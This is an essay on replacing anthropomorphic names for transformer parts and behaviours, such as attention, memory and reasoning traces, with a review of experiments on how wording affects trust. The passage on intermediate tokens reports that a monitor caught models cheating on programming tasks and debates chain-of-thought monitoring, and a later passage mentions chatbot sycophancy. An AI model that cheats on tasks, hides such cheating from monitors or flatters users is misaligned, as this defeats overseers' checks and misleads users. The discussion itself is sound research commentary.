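Breeden describes attention as a weighted average and renames the related terms. In his working paper, dated December 2025 and issued in January 2026, attention scores become "influence scores" and attention weights become "influence weights". The query, key and value matrices become W_A, W_B and W_C. Heads become "relations", and softmax becomes the "inverse multinomial logit", a statistician's term for the same function. He also gives the standard terms so that readers can follow other papers.

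He avoids "attention" because he thinks such metaphors can put off scientists from other fields, but the database terms "query", "key" and "value" bothered him more. He objects that there is no database, "so what is being queried?" On this view, renaming "attention" but keeping those three terms leaves the bigger problem unsolved.

The names W_A, W_B and W_C don't mislead because the letters have no everyday meaning. Like McDermott's G0034, they are arbitrary, so readers have to memorise which is which. Breeden explains that W_A applies to the position being updated, W_B extracts the features that decide how much another position counts, and W_C extracts what that other position contributes. Although he tries hard to avoid human metaphors, he finds them convenient when explaining the letters, and his summary describes W_A as giving what a position "is receptive to" and W_B as giving what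 another position "offers".

"Influence" is easier to understand than "kernel", but it implies more than the weights can show. A high weight shows only that a value had a large share in one average, while in ordinary English a thing has influence if the outcome would have been different without it. In the basic example, "sat" has a weight of 0.24 and a value of 4. If its value were 8.81, the weighted average of the other two values, deleting "sat" would leave the output unchanged, but its "influence weight" would still be 0.24. Even when a token does change the output of one head, later layers may cancel the change.

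"Relations" has a similar problem, because it suggests that each of the parallel parts of a transformer layer tracks one relation between words, such as that between a verb and its subject. Breeden acknowledges that some parts correspond roughly to relations that linguists recognise, while others blend several functions or have no obvious label. He has a fair complaint about "head", which makes him think of the read heads of a disk drive, each built for a particular job, whereas the parts of a transformer layer start with random numbers and differentiate during training. But a reader who doesn't know what "head" means may be better off than one who expects every head to represent a relation.

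His section on the mechanism has a plainer title, "Learned Weighted Averaging". This describes the arithmetic better than "influence" does, but "learned" could lead readers to think that training fixes the weights in the average. Training fixes only the matrices used to compute those weights.

### Token mixing

"Token mixing" became established through work on images. *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that cuts a picture into patches, treats each patch as a token, and arranges the numbers in a table with a row for each patch and a column, or channel, for each kind of information. One step, which the paper calls "token mixing", combines numbers down the columns and so mixes information between patches. Another, "channel mixing", combines numbers along the rows and so mixes information within a patch. Neither step uses attention, and after training both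 apply the same parameters to every picture.

"MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision" introduced terms, such as "token mixing", that cover several designs. Convolutional networks, transformers and the paper's own Mixer all combine information from different places in an image, by different means, and the new terms made it possible to compare them. After training on about 300 million images, the largest Mixer classified 87.94 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, against 88.55 per cent for a comparable transformer, and ran 2.5 times as fast. The paper argues that attention isn't necessary for good performance, but it doesn't object to the word and uses it throughout.

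Other papers soon put different operations in attention's place. *FNet* (2021) presents an "attention-free" transformer that mixes tokens with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. *FNetAR* (2021), which adapts this design to predicting text in order, describes the change as replacing "context-dependent" weights with a fixed rule based on token positions. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021) treats the "token mixer" as an interchangeable part. Using attention as the mixer gives a transformer, and using the step from *MLP-Mixer* gives a Mixer-like model.

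*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (2022) tests very simple operations in the token-mixer slot. One model uses a random mixer, which passes information between patches in a largely arbitrary way. Another uses an operation that leaves every token unchanged, so no mixing takes place. "Token mixer" therefore makes sense as a name for the slot, but it doesn't describe every operation that can fill it.

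*Hierarchical Shift Mixing*, a 2026 paper by Robert Forchheimer, uses "attention" only for the specific function of 2017 and "token mixing" for the broader class. He describes this as the usual practice for language models. On this usage, attention is one kind of token mixing, so replacing one term with the other loses information.

Suppose three tokens have values of 10, 4 and 0, and a token mixer gives each a fixed weight of one third. Its output is 4.67 whether the scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 10, 5 and 0, because it doesn't use the scores. Attention does use them, and with the second set it would output 9.96. Someone who knew only that a transformer "mixes tokens" could not tell which of these outputs to expect.

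The difference also affects performance, though perhaps less than one might guess. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, models with no token mixing performed near chance on most of the language-understanding tasks. Two versions that used the same weights for every input did fairly well, but a version whose weights varied with the input beat them by about 2 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Mixing alone is not enough, since another version that mixed tokens without comparing them in pairs scored 39.3 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, when it was used in every layer.

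"Input-dependent token mixing" restores the missing distinction. A reader can work out from the phrase that information passes between tokens in proportions that vary with the text. It is longer, but people can still say and remember it. The MIT textbook chapter *Transformers* has a shorter alternative, "dynamic pooling", where "pooling" means averaging and "dynamic" means that the network computes the weights from the input. This is a nearly exact description for readers who already know what pooling is, but others may think of pooled savings.

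Even the longer phrase, "input-dependent token mixing", covers more than attention. In one of the mixers that Forchheimer tests, a small network computes a "gate" from the current token. The mixer multiplies that token's numbers by the gate and adds an earlier token's numbers multiplied by 1 minus the gate. The gate can be negative. If it is −0.5, the current value is 4 and the earlier one is 10, the result is 13. This mixer fits the phrase but differs from attention, which takes a weighted average, because no weighted average of 4 and 10 can be 13. The phrase also leaves out that attention changes the information within each token, by multiplying vectors by the value matrix before averaging. These problems matter little to a general reader, but an engineer choosing between the two mixers would still need the word "attention" or the formula.

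### Messages

People who write about token mixing readily describe it as communication. Tolstikhin and colleagues say their token-mixing step allows "communication" between places in an image, and *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* uses the phrase "message passing between tokens". McCormick proposes adopting this language in his 2025 blog series, *Patterns and Messages*.

He is partly inspired by Transformer Circuits, a framework for analysing what the parts of a trained transformer do. In that framework, an attention head "reads" from a small part of a token's vector and "writes" to it, so heads can naturally be described as moving information from one token to another. This is a functional description, unlike "kernel smoothing".

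The proposal has a mathematical basis. Each head normally averages the value vectors, and another matrix then converts the result back to the full length of a token's vector. Both steps are linear, so the network could convert each value vector first and average afterwards with the same result. McCormick calls the converted vector a "message", a term already used for what passes along a link in graph neural networks, which process sets of linked points. He also merges the query and key matrices into one, which gives each token a "pattern" to compare with the vector of the token being updated.

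Engineers have good reasons not to build the merged version. Llama 3 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and 128 per head, so producing one message with a merged matrix would take about 16 million multiplications instead of 1 million. The merged form also hides that each head can affect only a small part of a token's vector. McCormick says his terms are meant to aid teaching and analysis, not to replace the standard ones.

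"Message" makes it clear, as "attention" does not, that the token being updated has no part in making the other tokens' messages. Within a given layer and head, the message from "cat" is the same whichever token receives it, and only its weight changes. To McCormick, "attention" implies that the token being updated chooses and extracts what is relevant to it.

He then suggests another way to see the process, in which the other tokens are "deciding whether (and how strongly) to communicate their message". This is more anthropomorphic than "attention", because it describes many tokens as communicating, while "attention" suggests only one token that attends. No token decides anything. The weight is computed from the receiving token's query and the sending token's key, so neither token determines it alone.

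Whether "message" is neutral depends on the audience. Programmers routinely write software in which programs send each other messages, and they don't suppose the programs mean anything by them. Most other people think of a message as something a person composes for someone to understand. To them, "the tokens exchange messages" could easily sound more like a mind at work than "the layer uses attention" does. The word doesn't name a mental faculty, but it fails the test that a new name shouldn't mislead in a new way.

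It also gives the wrong idea of the result. Messages normally arrive separately, so the recipient can read them one at a time. "Sat" receives a single blend, 7.63, which doesn't show that it came from 10, 4 and 0. "Moving information" is less misleading, but it implies that the information leaves its original place, and the vector for "cat" stays where it is after contributing to the one for "sat". "Passing on information" avoids this problem and is probably the best short functional description for a general reader, as long as the writer adds that the information arrives mixed together.

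The problem with "pattern" is that researchers already use it for something else. Xue and colleagues, for instance, use "attention patterns" to mean the arrangement of the weights across a text. McCormick himself admits that the word is rather generic and may conflict with other uses.

"Input-dependent token mixing" does best on the four tests for a reader who wants to know what the operation does, if it comes with an explanation that the mixing is a weighted average. "Kernel smoothing" is more precise for statisticians, but "attention" is still the only short name that distinguishes the 2017 formula from the alternatives.

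| Name | What it states | What it omits or wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Some tokens count for more than others | Omits the averaging; suggests a mental faculty |
| Kernel smoothing | A weighted average, with weights based on similarity | Omits that training shapes the similarity measure; suggests an estimate of a true value |
| Influence weights | Tokens contribute in different proportions | Omits how the network sets the proportions; suggests a measured effect on the outcome |
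| Token mixing | Information from different tokens is combined | Omits whether the proportions depend on the input |
| Input-dependent token mixing | Tokens are combined in proportions that vary with the input | Omits that the result is a weighted average |
| Dynamic pooling | An average whose weights vary with the input | Omits what is being averaged; "pooling" is jargon |
| Messages | Information passes from one token to another | Omits the blending; suggests senders who mean something |

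## What could "memory" and other mental names be replaced with?

The usual plain substitute for "memory" is "context", which has long been an ordinary word for the text around a passage. It suits one of the four things called memory well, since engineers already speak of the context window. A user who hears that their dog's name "was in the context" can work out that they typed it or some software inserted it, and that it will stop having an effect once the conversation becomes too long for the window. They can't work out any of this from "the chatbot remembered".

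"Context" is a poor name for the key-value cache, which comes from the text in the window but holds vectors. At 6,144 numbers per token, the cache for "the cat sat" would contain 18,432 numbers, and nobody could read the three words from them. The trained weights aren't context, because they are the same whatever the user types. Saved notes are a borderline case, since they become context only when software inserts them. Starting a new conversation clears the context but not the notes, so a user who thought "context" covered both would believe the dog's name was gone while the company still had it.

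Using "context" for everything would therefore replace one overloaded word with another. "Cache" is a good name for the stored vectors, because in computing it means a store of results that software can delete and rebuild. The name is misleading if software deletes some of the vectors to save space and never recalculates them, because the output can then change. For the weights, "stored parameters" is accurate, but "stored" may suggest that each fact has its own place, like a record in a file. "Trained parameters" avoids this and makes clear that the numbers came from training. "Saved text" is the plainest of the names, and it covers both a user's own words and a summary that the model wrote. It also prompts readers to ask who saved the text, which "memory" does not.

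| What people call memory | Plainer name | "The chatbot remembered the dog's name" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Context | The name was in the context |
| Key-value cache | Cache | The software reused earlier calculations on the name |
| Trained weights | Trained parameters | The model could produce the name because of its training |
| Notes from old conversations | Saved text | The software inserted a saved note containing the name |

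A more cautious option is to describe only the output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relays Mitchell's advice to use deflationary language and suggests replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". "The output contained the dog's name" is true in all four cases, so it implies nothing false. But a user who wants to remove the name learns no more from this wording than from "remembered".

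### "Store" and "memory" in computing

Early computer designers faced a similar choice. Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer in the 1830s, called the part that held numbers the "store". John von Neumann used "memory" in his 1945 report on the design of an electronic computer, and compared parts of the machine with neurons. Alan Turing preferred "store" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He compared it with the paper a human clerk uses for calculations and the paper the clerk's rules are printed on. He wrote that part of the store would correspond to memory only if the clerk worked partly in their head.

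Turing's comparison fits the context window, because the text in it is much like writing on a sheet of paper in front of the clerk. But replacing "memory" with "store" would still leave one word for several things. Turing used "store" for both the working paper and the rule book, and in a chatbot it could cover the cache, the parameters and the saved text.

"Memory" became the standard term, and it seems to have done little harm in ordinary computing. People who buy a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory don't expect it to remember things the way a person does. Chatbots are a harder case because they produce sentences like "I remember you mentioned your dog", which bring human memory to mind.

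### "Key-value memories"

Researchers also use "memory" for a transformer's feed-forward networks, which modify each token separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021). They treat the first of each network's two matrices as a list of keys and the second as a list of values. In the basic 2017 model, each feed-forward network has 2,048 key-value pairs.

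Suppose there are only three key-value pairs. The token's vector has dot products of 3, 1 and −2 with the keys, and the values are 10, 4 and 7. The network changes −2 to 0 and adds up 3 × 10, 1 × 4 and 0 × 7, which gives 34. Attention could not produce 34 from these values, because it takes a weighted average, which here cannot exceed 10. Attention also computes its keys and values from the tokens in the window, whereas training fixes the network's.

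The name has some support beyond this arithmetic. Geva and colleagues sampled keys from a trained model and found the training passages that gave each key its highest scores. People who read the passages found recurring patterns, such as the same last word or the same subject. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring word matched the word that came next after its key's top passage far more often than chance, though only in a few per cent of cases. This is some evidence that the pairs hold traces of the training text, which is the kind of evidence McDermott's rule requires before anyone uses a flattering name.

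Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated hundreds of key-value pairs at once, and that the layer's overall prediction often differed from the prediction of every individual pair. "Memory" could lead readers to expect the network to retrieve one stored item. "Key-value memory" is also easy to confuse with "key-value cache", which involves different keys and values. "Feed-forward network" has no psychological meaning, so a writer can keep that name and describe the findings in a sentence.

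### Neurons, nodes and Pavlov's dogs

*Unhype Artificial 'Intelligence'!* (Hunger, 2023) proposes new names for the network and for the field. Hunger first posted the list as a tweet in 2021, then published it in this working paper for a German art project. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "automated pattern recognition", "machine learning" becomes "machine conditioning", and "neural network" becomes "weighted network". A "neuron" becomes a "weight" in the tweet and a "node or weight" in the paper. Hunger offers the list tentatively and says it has problems of its own.

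He has a reasonable case against "neuron". He argues that nothing similar to a biological neuron is involved, and quotes François Chollet, the creator of a widely used machine-learning library, as saying that engineers had dropped the techniques actually inspired by biology and that the techniques that lasted, including multi-head attention, make no biological sense.

"Node" is a good replacement. It is short, engineers already use it, and it means only a point where links in a network meet. A node differs from a weight, which is the number attached to a link. The first matrix in a feed-forward network of the 2017 model connects 512 inputs to 2,048 nodes with 1,048,576 weights. A node's output changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Hunger cites a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on reading handwritten postcodes as a precedent for saying "weights". That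 paper separately reports 1,256 "units", another word for nodes, and 9,760 independent parameters.

"Weighted network" implies nothing false, but it also describes a road map with a distance marked on every road. Newell and Simon's term "complex information processing" was also too broad.

"Machine conditioning" is the least successful of the names. Hunger compared training, which adjusts a network's weights over many repetitions, to Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog that repeatedly hears a signal before it gets food begins to salivate at the signal alone. But the dog has a body and an appetite, and the network's arithmetic has no counterpart to either. Psychologists also class conditioning as a kind of learning, so the new name still implies that machines learn, which Hunger wanted to deny. He thinks learning requires a self and the ability to reflect, but psychologists use the word more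 loosely and have found conditioning in sea slugs.

Hunger admits that "conditioning" is "not precise enough". He reports an objection from a colleague, Yiannis Colakides, that a dog trained to find drugs at least knows it will get a treat. Hunger then tries "machine forming", which he says "simply does not work". His next attempt, "auto-refigurative parametric machines", makes him wonder whether he has arrived in "language hell". He eventually doubts that "learning" has a direct replacement and advises writers to avoid active verbs instead. This advice is hard to follow, and Hunger himself writes of nodes that "decide" whether to let a signal pass when he explains how training works.

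He does describe the process plainly, as the repeated testing and adjustment of parameters. Statisticians call this "fitting", as in fitting a line to data. The sentence "the engineers fitted the model to a large collection of text" is short and accurate, and it makes clear who did the work. It leaves out that a fitted model can also do well on text it has never processed, which "learning" at least suggests.

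### Lists for whole sentences

*De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* (Inie, Zukerman and Bender, *First Monday*, 2026) sorts human-like wording into eight categories, according to Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"*. The categories are cognition ("learning"), products of cognition ("skills"), emotion ("struggling"), communication ("answering"), agency ("helping"), human roles ("tutor"), names and pronouns, and biological metaphors ("consuming information").

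Some of Bender and Inie's substitutions are better than the originals. "Image labelling" for "image recognition" and "automatic transcription" for "speech recognition" are about as short, and they describe the program's output. Hunger's list, however, keeps "recognition", whose prefix "re-" sounds passive to him. Bender and Inie count "recognize" among the words that wrongly attribute cognition to a system.

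Other substitutions can hide what developers and companies did, although Bender and Inie particularly want writers to say who did what. Inie, Zukerman and Bender would change "the model shows bias" to "the model reflects bias", but "reflects" suggests that all the bias came from the world, when some of it may come from choices the developers made. They would also change "the model consumes data" to "data is used in setting model weights", which leaves out the company that collected the data.

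They returned to the subject in June 2026 with a wording guide in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It suggests, for example, calling an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software) a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". Few people will regularly use a phrase that long. "Unverified" is also a criticism, and it would become false if somebody verified the software.

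Barreiro (2026), in *Quando as Máquinas “Pensam”* ("When Machines 'Think'"), compiled a Portuguese list of human-like expressions by hand from research papers, technical documentation and popular articles, without a systematic sample, and proposed functional replacements for ten of them. All ten are verbs, so the replacements don't cover nouns such as "memory". "The model decides" becomes "the system selects the output with the highest probability", which is often untrue because many programs pick the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.9 and "Porto" has 0.1, such a program will choose "Porto" about one time in ten.

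Barreiro's list replaces "remembers" with "retains learned patterns". That works when a model outputs the name of a president's dog from its training text. It is wrong when the model outputs the name of the user's own dog, which the user typed a minute earlier, because that name is in the context and not in any learned pattern. The replacement also keeps the word "learned", although the same list changes "the system learns" to "the model adjusts parameters during training".

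A replacement name can add a mental word that the original lacked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a proposal by Voinea and colleagues to rename the "digital twin", a system that imitates a particular person, as an "AI Simulation of an Individual Mind".

These lists offer little help to anyone renaming the parts of a transformer. Barreiro has no entry for a component. Only one of Glessmer's examples, about setting model weights, mentions a part of the network, and it doesn't rename that part. Hunger renames the neuron but not attention or memory. A writer could follow all three lists and still describe a transformer as having attention heads and a memory. This is reasonable given the lists' purpose, since the public encounters "the AI understands" far more often than the names of components.

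### "Intermediate tokens"

Many recent models write a long text before giving an answer, and companies and researchers call this text "reasoning", "thinking" or a "chain of thought". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues propose the name "intermediate tokens" in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They accept that models often answer more accurately when they write such text first, but object to the assumption that it shows how the model arrived at the answer.

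Their best evidence comes from experiments with mazes. A general chatbot's text is hard to check, so the group trained transformers to imitate A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the shortest path. Each training example contained a maze, the log of the A* search and the path it found. The logs have a strict format, so software can check whether a trained model's log is a valid search. The validity of a model's log was only loosely correlated with whether its path was correct.

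The researchers then trained other models on mazes that were each paired with the log from a different maze. These models did as well as the first ones or better, even though the logs were irrelevant to the mazes. Accuracy dipped only when the training set mixed correct logs with swapped ones. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than its meaning. In another test, a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote very long logs for mazes with no walls, so the length of the text is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

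This shows that text can look like the record of a search, and improve the answers, without being such a record. It is weaker evidence about general models that write in English, whose text, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge, may not be directly checkable in this way. They also describe a study in which people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's intermediate text or a summary of it. That study varied what people saw, not what the text was called, so readers might trust fluent text just as much under the heading "intermediate tokens".

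"Intermediate tokens" is less ambiguous than "reasoning", an advantage its supporters could emphasize more. Some products hide the text a model writes and show the user a tidied summary. "Reasoning" can refer to either, while "intermediate tokens" refers only to the original text. Kambhampati and colleagues also use "derivational trace" as a neutral term for the same thing in people and machines, but this is a worse choice. A derivation is a series of steps from which a conclusion follows, and they question whether the answer follows from the text.

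The best objection to the name "intermediate tokens" is that it leaves out what the text does when the answer depends on it. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and answers 408. An experimenter changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue, and the answer becomes 418. The answer evidently depended on the content of the text. "Intermediate tokens" describes this text and the swapped maze logs equally well, so it loses an important distinction. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some of the text may make sense as reasoning, but they think this may be accidental and that users shouldn't rely on it.

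The text can also help people detect misbehaviour. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that an automated monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it had access to this text than when it had only the model's actions. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which comes from the same line of research as the maze experiments, calls it unwise to rely on the text for safety monitoring until there is better evidence that it corresponds to the computation inside the model. Both can be right, because text that often reveals cheating is worth reading even if innocent-looking text doesn't prove that the model behaved well.

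The old metaphor has also helped and hindered research. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) lists the idea that models must reason in natural language among the human-centred assumptions that hold the field back. But it says that insights from psychology and cognitive science made chain-of-thought prompting possible, and it recommends using both anthropomorphic and non-anthropomorphic approaches.

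Outside technical papers, "intermediate tokens" could confuse newcomers, who may not know what a token is and could take "intermediate" to mean somewhere in the middle layers of the network. "The text a model writes before its answer" is longer but needs no explanation. A writer can fairly call that text "working" where an experiment like the one with 68 and 78 has shown that the answer depends on the text's content.

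## Does a change of wording change what people believe?

The case for neutral names rests partly on the psychological claim that people who hear "attention" will come to believe something different from people who hear "token mixing". This could be true of the general public but false of researchers, or of students learning how a transformer works. The experiments described here tested members of the public and changed the names or descriptions of whole systems.

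### Ten names for one kind of system

Researchers who study how people react to automated decisions have used many terms for the system, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested ten of these terms in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* Each of 397 people, most in the United Kingdom, saw one term, with no further description, and rated statements about the system from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight of the statements were about human-like qualities, such as having beliefs, desires, intentions or "a mind on its own".

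"Artificial intelligence" averaged 2.39 on these eight statements and "computer program" 1.76. The paper's standard deviations for this scale repeat the averages, which must be a printing error, but the standard errors in the regression imply a standard deviation of about 0.58 within each group. The gap is roughly one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. All ten averages were below the midpoint of 3, so people tended to disagree that any of these things has a mind, and the name changed how firmly they disagreed.

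A term's score is hard to predict from how psychological it sounds. "Decision support system" scored 2.33, almost as high as "artificial intelligence", while "machine learning" scored 2.09 and "robot" 1.90. People may have responded to the word "decision", or they may have guessed because they didn't know the term. Replacing "artificial intelligence" with "decision support system" would have lowered the score very little.

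People can evidently think a machine is very capable without thinking it has a mind. Bender and Inie point out that people associate "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "machine learning" or "decision support system". Langer and colleagues did find this, but "computer" had the highest competence rating (4.23, against 4.01 for "artificial intelligence") and the lowest rating for human-like qualities (1.65).

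The same participants then compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The name had no significant effect on these comparisons. No term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale, whereas the average rating for diagnosing mental illness was 1.73 points lower than for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing the system with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human". A name may also matter less once people know what the system is supposed to do.

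### Does a human-like name make people trust a system?

In a second experiment, Langer and colleagues gave 622 people a story about a worker. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Each story used one of six terms for the system or had a manager make the decision instead, and people rated their trust from 1 to 7. The table combines these ratings with those from the first experiment.

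| Term | Human-like qualities (1–5) | Competence (1–5) | Trust in evaluating Chris (1–7) | Trust in assigning his work (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 1.93 | 3.44 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Robot | 1.90 | 3.85 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 1.82 | 3.71 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 1.76 | 4.10 | 2.66 | 5.28 |

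Critics of human-like language worry that it produces too much trust. In the evaluation story, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least. They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more, about one standard deviation. But in the assignment story, they trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least. These results don't show that either name makes people more trusting in general. The task mattered more than the name. People trusted "artificial intelligence" almost two and a half points more for assigning work than for evaluating a person.

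The terms also affected whether the experiment confirmed an earlier one. In 2018, Min Kyung Lee found no significant difference between trust in a manager and trust in an "algorithm" that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. Those four included "algorithm", the word Lee used, so wording can't fully explain the disagreement.

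Langer and colleagues did this work before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. "Artificial intelligence" now makes many people think of a chatbot they have used, so the exact scores are probably out of date.

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whole descriptions, which gave human-like wording more chance to have an effect. They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two shopping assistants, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one human-like and one plain. For every pair, each of the 954 participants saw the human-like pitch for one product, chosen at random, and the plain pitch for the other. They then chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, or the one they thought would give users better output. Some answered both questions.

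On the first question, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51 per cent against 49). The difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way if every choice were independent. Each person made several choices, so it should be somewhat wider, but a large average effect on these choices is still unlikely. The result for better output was similar, at 2,529 against 2,439. People who knew more about computers chose the human-like description about as often as the rest.

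In the first of the two studies, words that describe a product as knowing or thinking seemed to be an exception, and people chose those versions 56.5 per cent of the time. In the second study, Inie and colleagues used this kind of wording for other products, and the preference disappeared (49.8 per cent). They described the original products, recommendation systems and personal assistants, as agents instead, and people again preferred the human-like versions. The preference was probably due to something about those products rather than the thinking words.

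However, the forced choice is less sensitive to wording when people already prefer one product. In the first study, about 80 per cent of people chose the shopping assistant Shoppr over its rival, whichever description it had, so wording could only change the answers of those who were close to undecided. Participants' comments also suggest that some preferences had little to do with wording. One person would trust AI to transport goods sooner than passengers, which is a reason to prefer a self-driving lorry to a self-driving taxi under any description. A test in which people saw two descriptions of the same product would be more sensitive.

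Bender and Inie both co-authored this paper, but in their 2026 article they write that human-like language promotes misplaced trust, and they don't mention the result. They could reasonably reply that choosing between two imaginary products is very different from relying on a real chatbot for months, and that the article is also about design, such as chatbots that call themselves "I". Those points suggest that the claim is untested, but they aren't evidence for it.

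### Machines, tools and companions

Most of the dispute about "attention" concerns whether people attribute minds to models, which is different from whether they trust them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tests mind attribution directly. The researchers wrote three video scripts presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and measured which mental capacities people attributed to the models. As the title indicates, the companion presentation affected those attributions. A second study examined whether the presentation also affects how much people rely on a language model's answers to factual questions.

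This supports the general idea that presentation can influence beliefs about minds. It is weaker evidence that renaming a component would change them, because a script about companionship differs from a script about machinery in much more than one word. A viewer might respond to the suggestion of a relationship without noticing any particular technical term.

### How common is human-like wording in research?

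If wording does affect beliefs, it matters how much human-like wording researchers use. *AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures this with pronouns. English speakers normally call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it", so the program blanks out a term such as "the model" and calculates which pronoun fits the gap better. Counting words such as "understand" from a list would miss a lot of human-like wording and would also count sentences about people.

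The program gets the probabilities from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts missing words. The program then divides the total probability of the human pronouns by that of the non-human ones and takes the natural logarithm. A score of zero means both kinds of pronoun fit equally well. Suppose RoBERTa gives the human pronouns a probability of 0.30 and "it" 0.10 for the sentence "The model struggles with long texts". The ratio is 3 and the score is 1.10. For "We tested the model on long texts", the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.40, which give a ratio of 0.05 and a score of −3.0.

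To check the method, two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without knowing the scores. Sentences they considered human-like were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, so in a typical research sentence "it" fits far better than "he" or "she".

The method measures how a sentence treats a model, which can differ from what the sentence claims about it. One of the paper's high-scoring examples states that large language models "don't actually think" and tend to make elementary mistakes. A low-scoring example credits DeepMind with making models that can mimic human cognition. The scores differ because the models are the grammatical subject of the first sentence, while in the second they are something that a company makes. "Achieve" is also among the verbs most typical of high scores, though "the model achieves 90 per cent accuracy"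 hardly implies a mind. Cheng and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because RoBERTa learned from text that was already full of human-like metaphors. The method may miss some metaphors for that reason, but it also counts some sentences that it shouldn't, so the results may not be a lower bound.

They applied it to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and to about 55,000 from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing. Scores rose over time in both sets. Papers about language models scored higher than others, and news headlines about research scored higher than the abstracts. Headline scores did not rise significantly over the period.

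Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng give more recent figures in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. In the ACL Anthology, the proportion of such abstracts rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. That is an increase of 120 per cent. Their introduction gives about 150 per cent, but rounding could explain the difference.

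Their more recent figures have a bigger problem, because the text and the accompanying chart can't both be right. According to the text, which covers 158,847 computer science abstracts posted online in 2023 and 2024, the proportion with at least one human-like sentence rose from 34 to 40 per cent. Among abstracts that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent. But the chart's axis only runs from 12 to 30 per cent. Its caption describes abstracts with more than one human-like sentence, which would produce lower figures, but the ACL chart has the same caption and agrees with the text. The lower range fits better with the 11 per cent for language research in 2022, since Cheng and colleagues had found that language papers score higher than most. The safest conclusion is that the proportion rose during those two years from an uncertain level.

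These figures would change little if everyone stopped saying "attention". The program blanks out only terms on a list, such as "model", "system", "network" and "algorithm", plus names for language models. In "the model uses attention to combine tokens", it scores "the model", and "attention" is only a neighbouring word that may affect which pronoun fits. A sentence such as "attention has a memory of earlier tokens" would get no score because it contains no listed term. The figures measure how often researchers write about systems as if they were people, which is a different habit from giving components mental names.

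### Do the names affect researchers' ideas?

Frequent use of human terms doesn't show that they influence anyone's thinking. In the ACL Anthology, scores rose at about the time of major advances in neural networks. Researchers may have begun to describe models in human terms because the models had started to produce more human-like text.

Ibrahim and Cheng argue that assuming that models are like people influences research. They give the example of "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Someone who thinks of it as a character flaw may try to fix it with instructions about being independent and assertive, while someone who thinks of it as a pattern in the output may look at the training data instead. The word "hallucination" makes invented text sound like a malfunction, though Ibrahim and Cheng cite work suggesting that such text can be valuable for storytelling.

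These accounts of how a name could narrow a search are plausible, but they have no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same researchers would have tried if the problem had a different name. One of Ibrahim and Cheng's own examples also suggests that a name need not narrow the search. They praise Hao and colleagues' *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* for abandoning the assumption that reasoning needs human language. Its model passes vectors from step to step instead of writing out words. Hao and colleagues kept the word "reason" but dropped the human-like method, much as MLP-Mixer's inventors kept using the word "attention" after dropping the mechanism.

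An experiment could answer this question better than examples like these. Groups of researchers could read the same description of a mechanism and the same puzzling result, with a different name for the mechanism in each group, and then try to explain the result. If those who read "attention" more often proposed that the network had failed to notice something, the name would have affected their hypotheses.

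### Do neutral names help learners?

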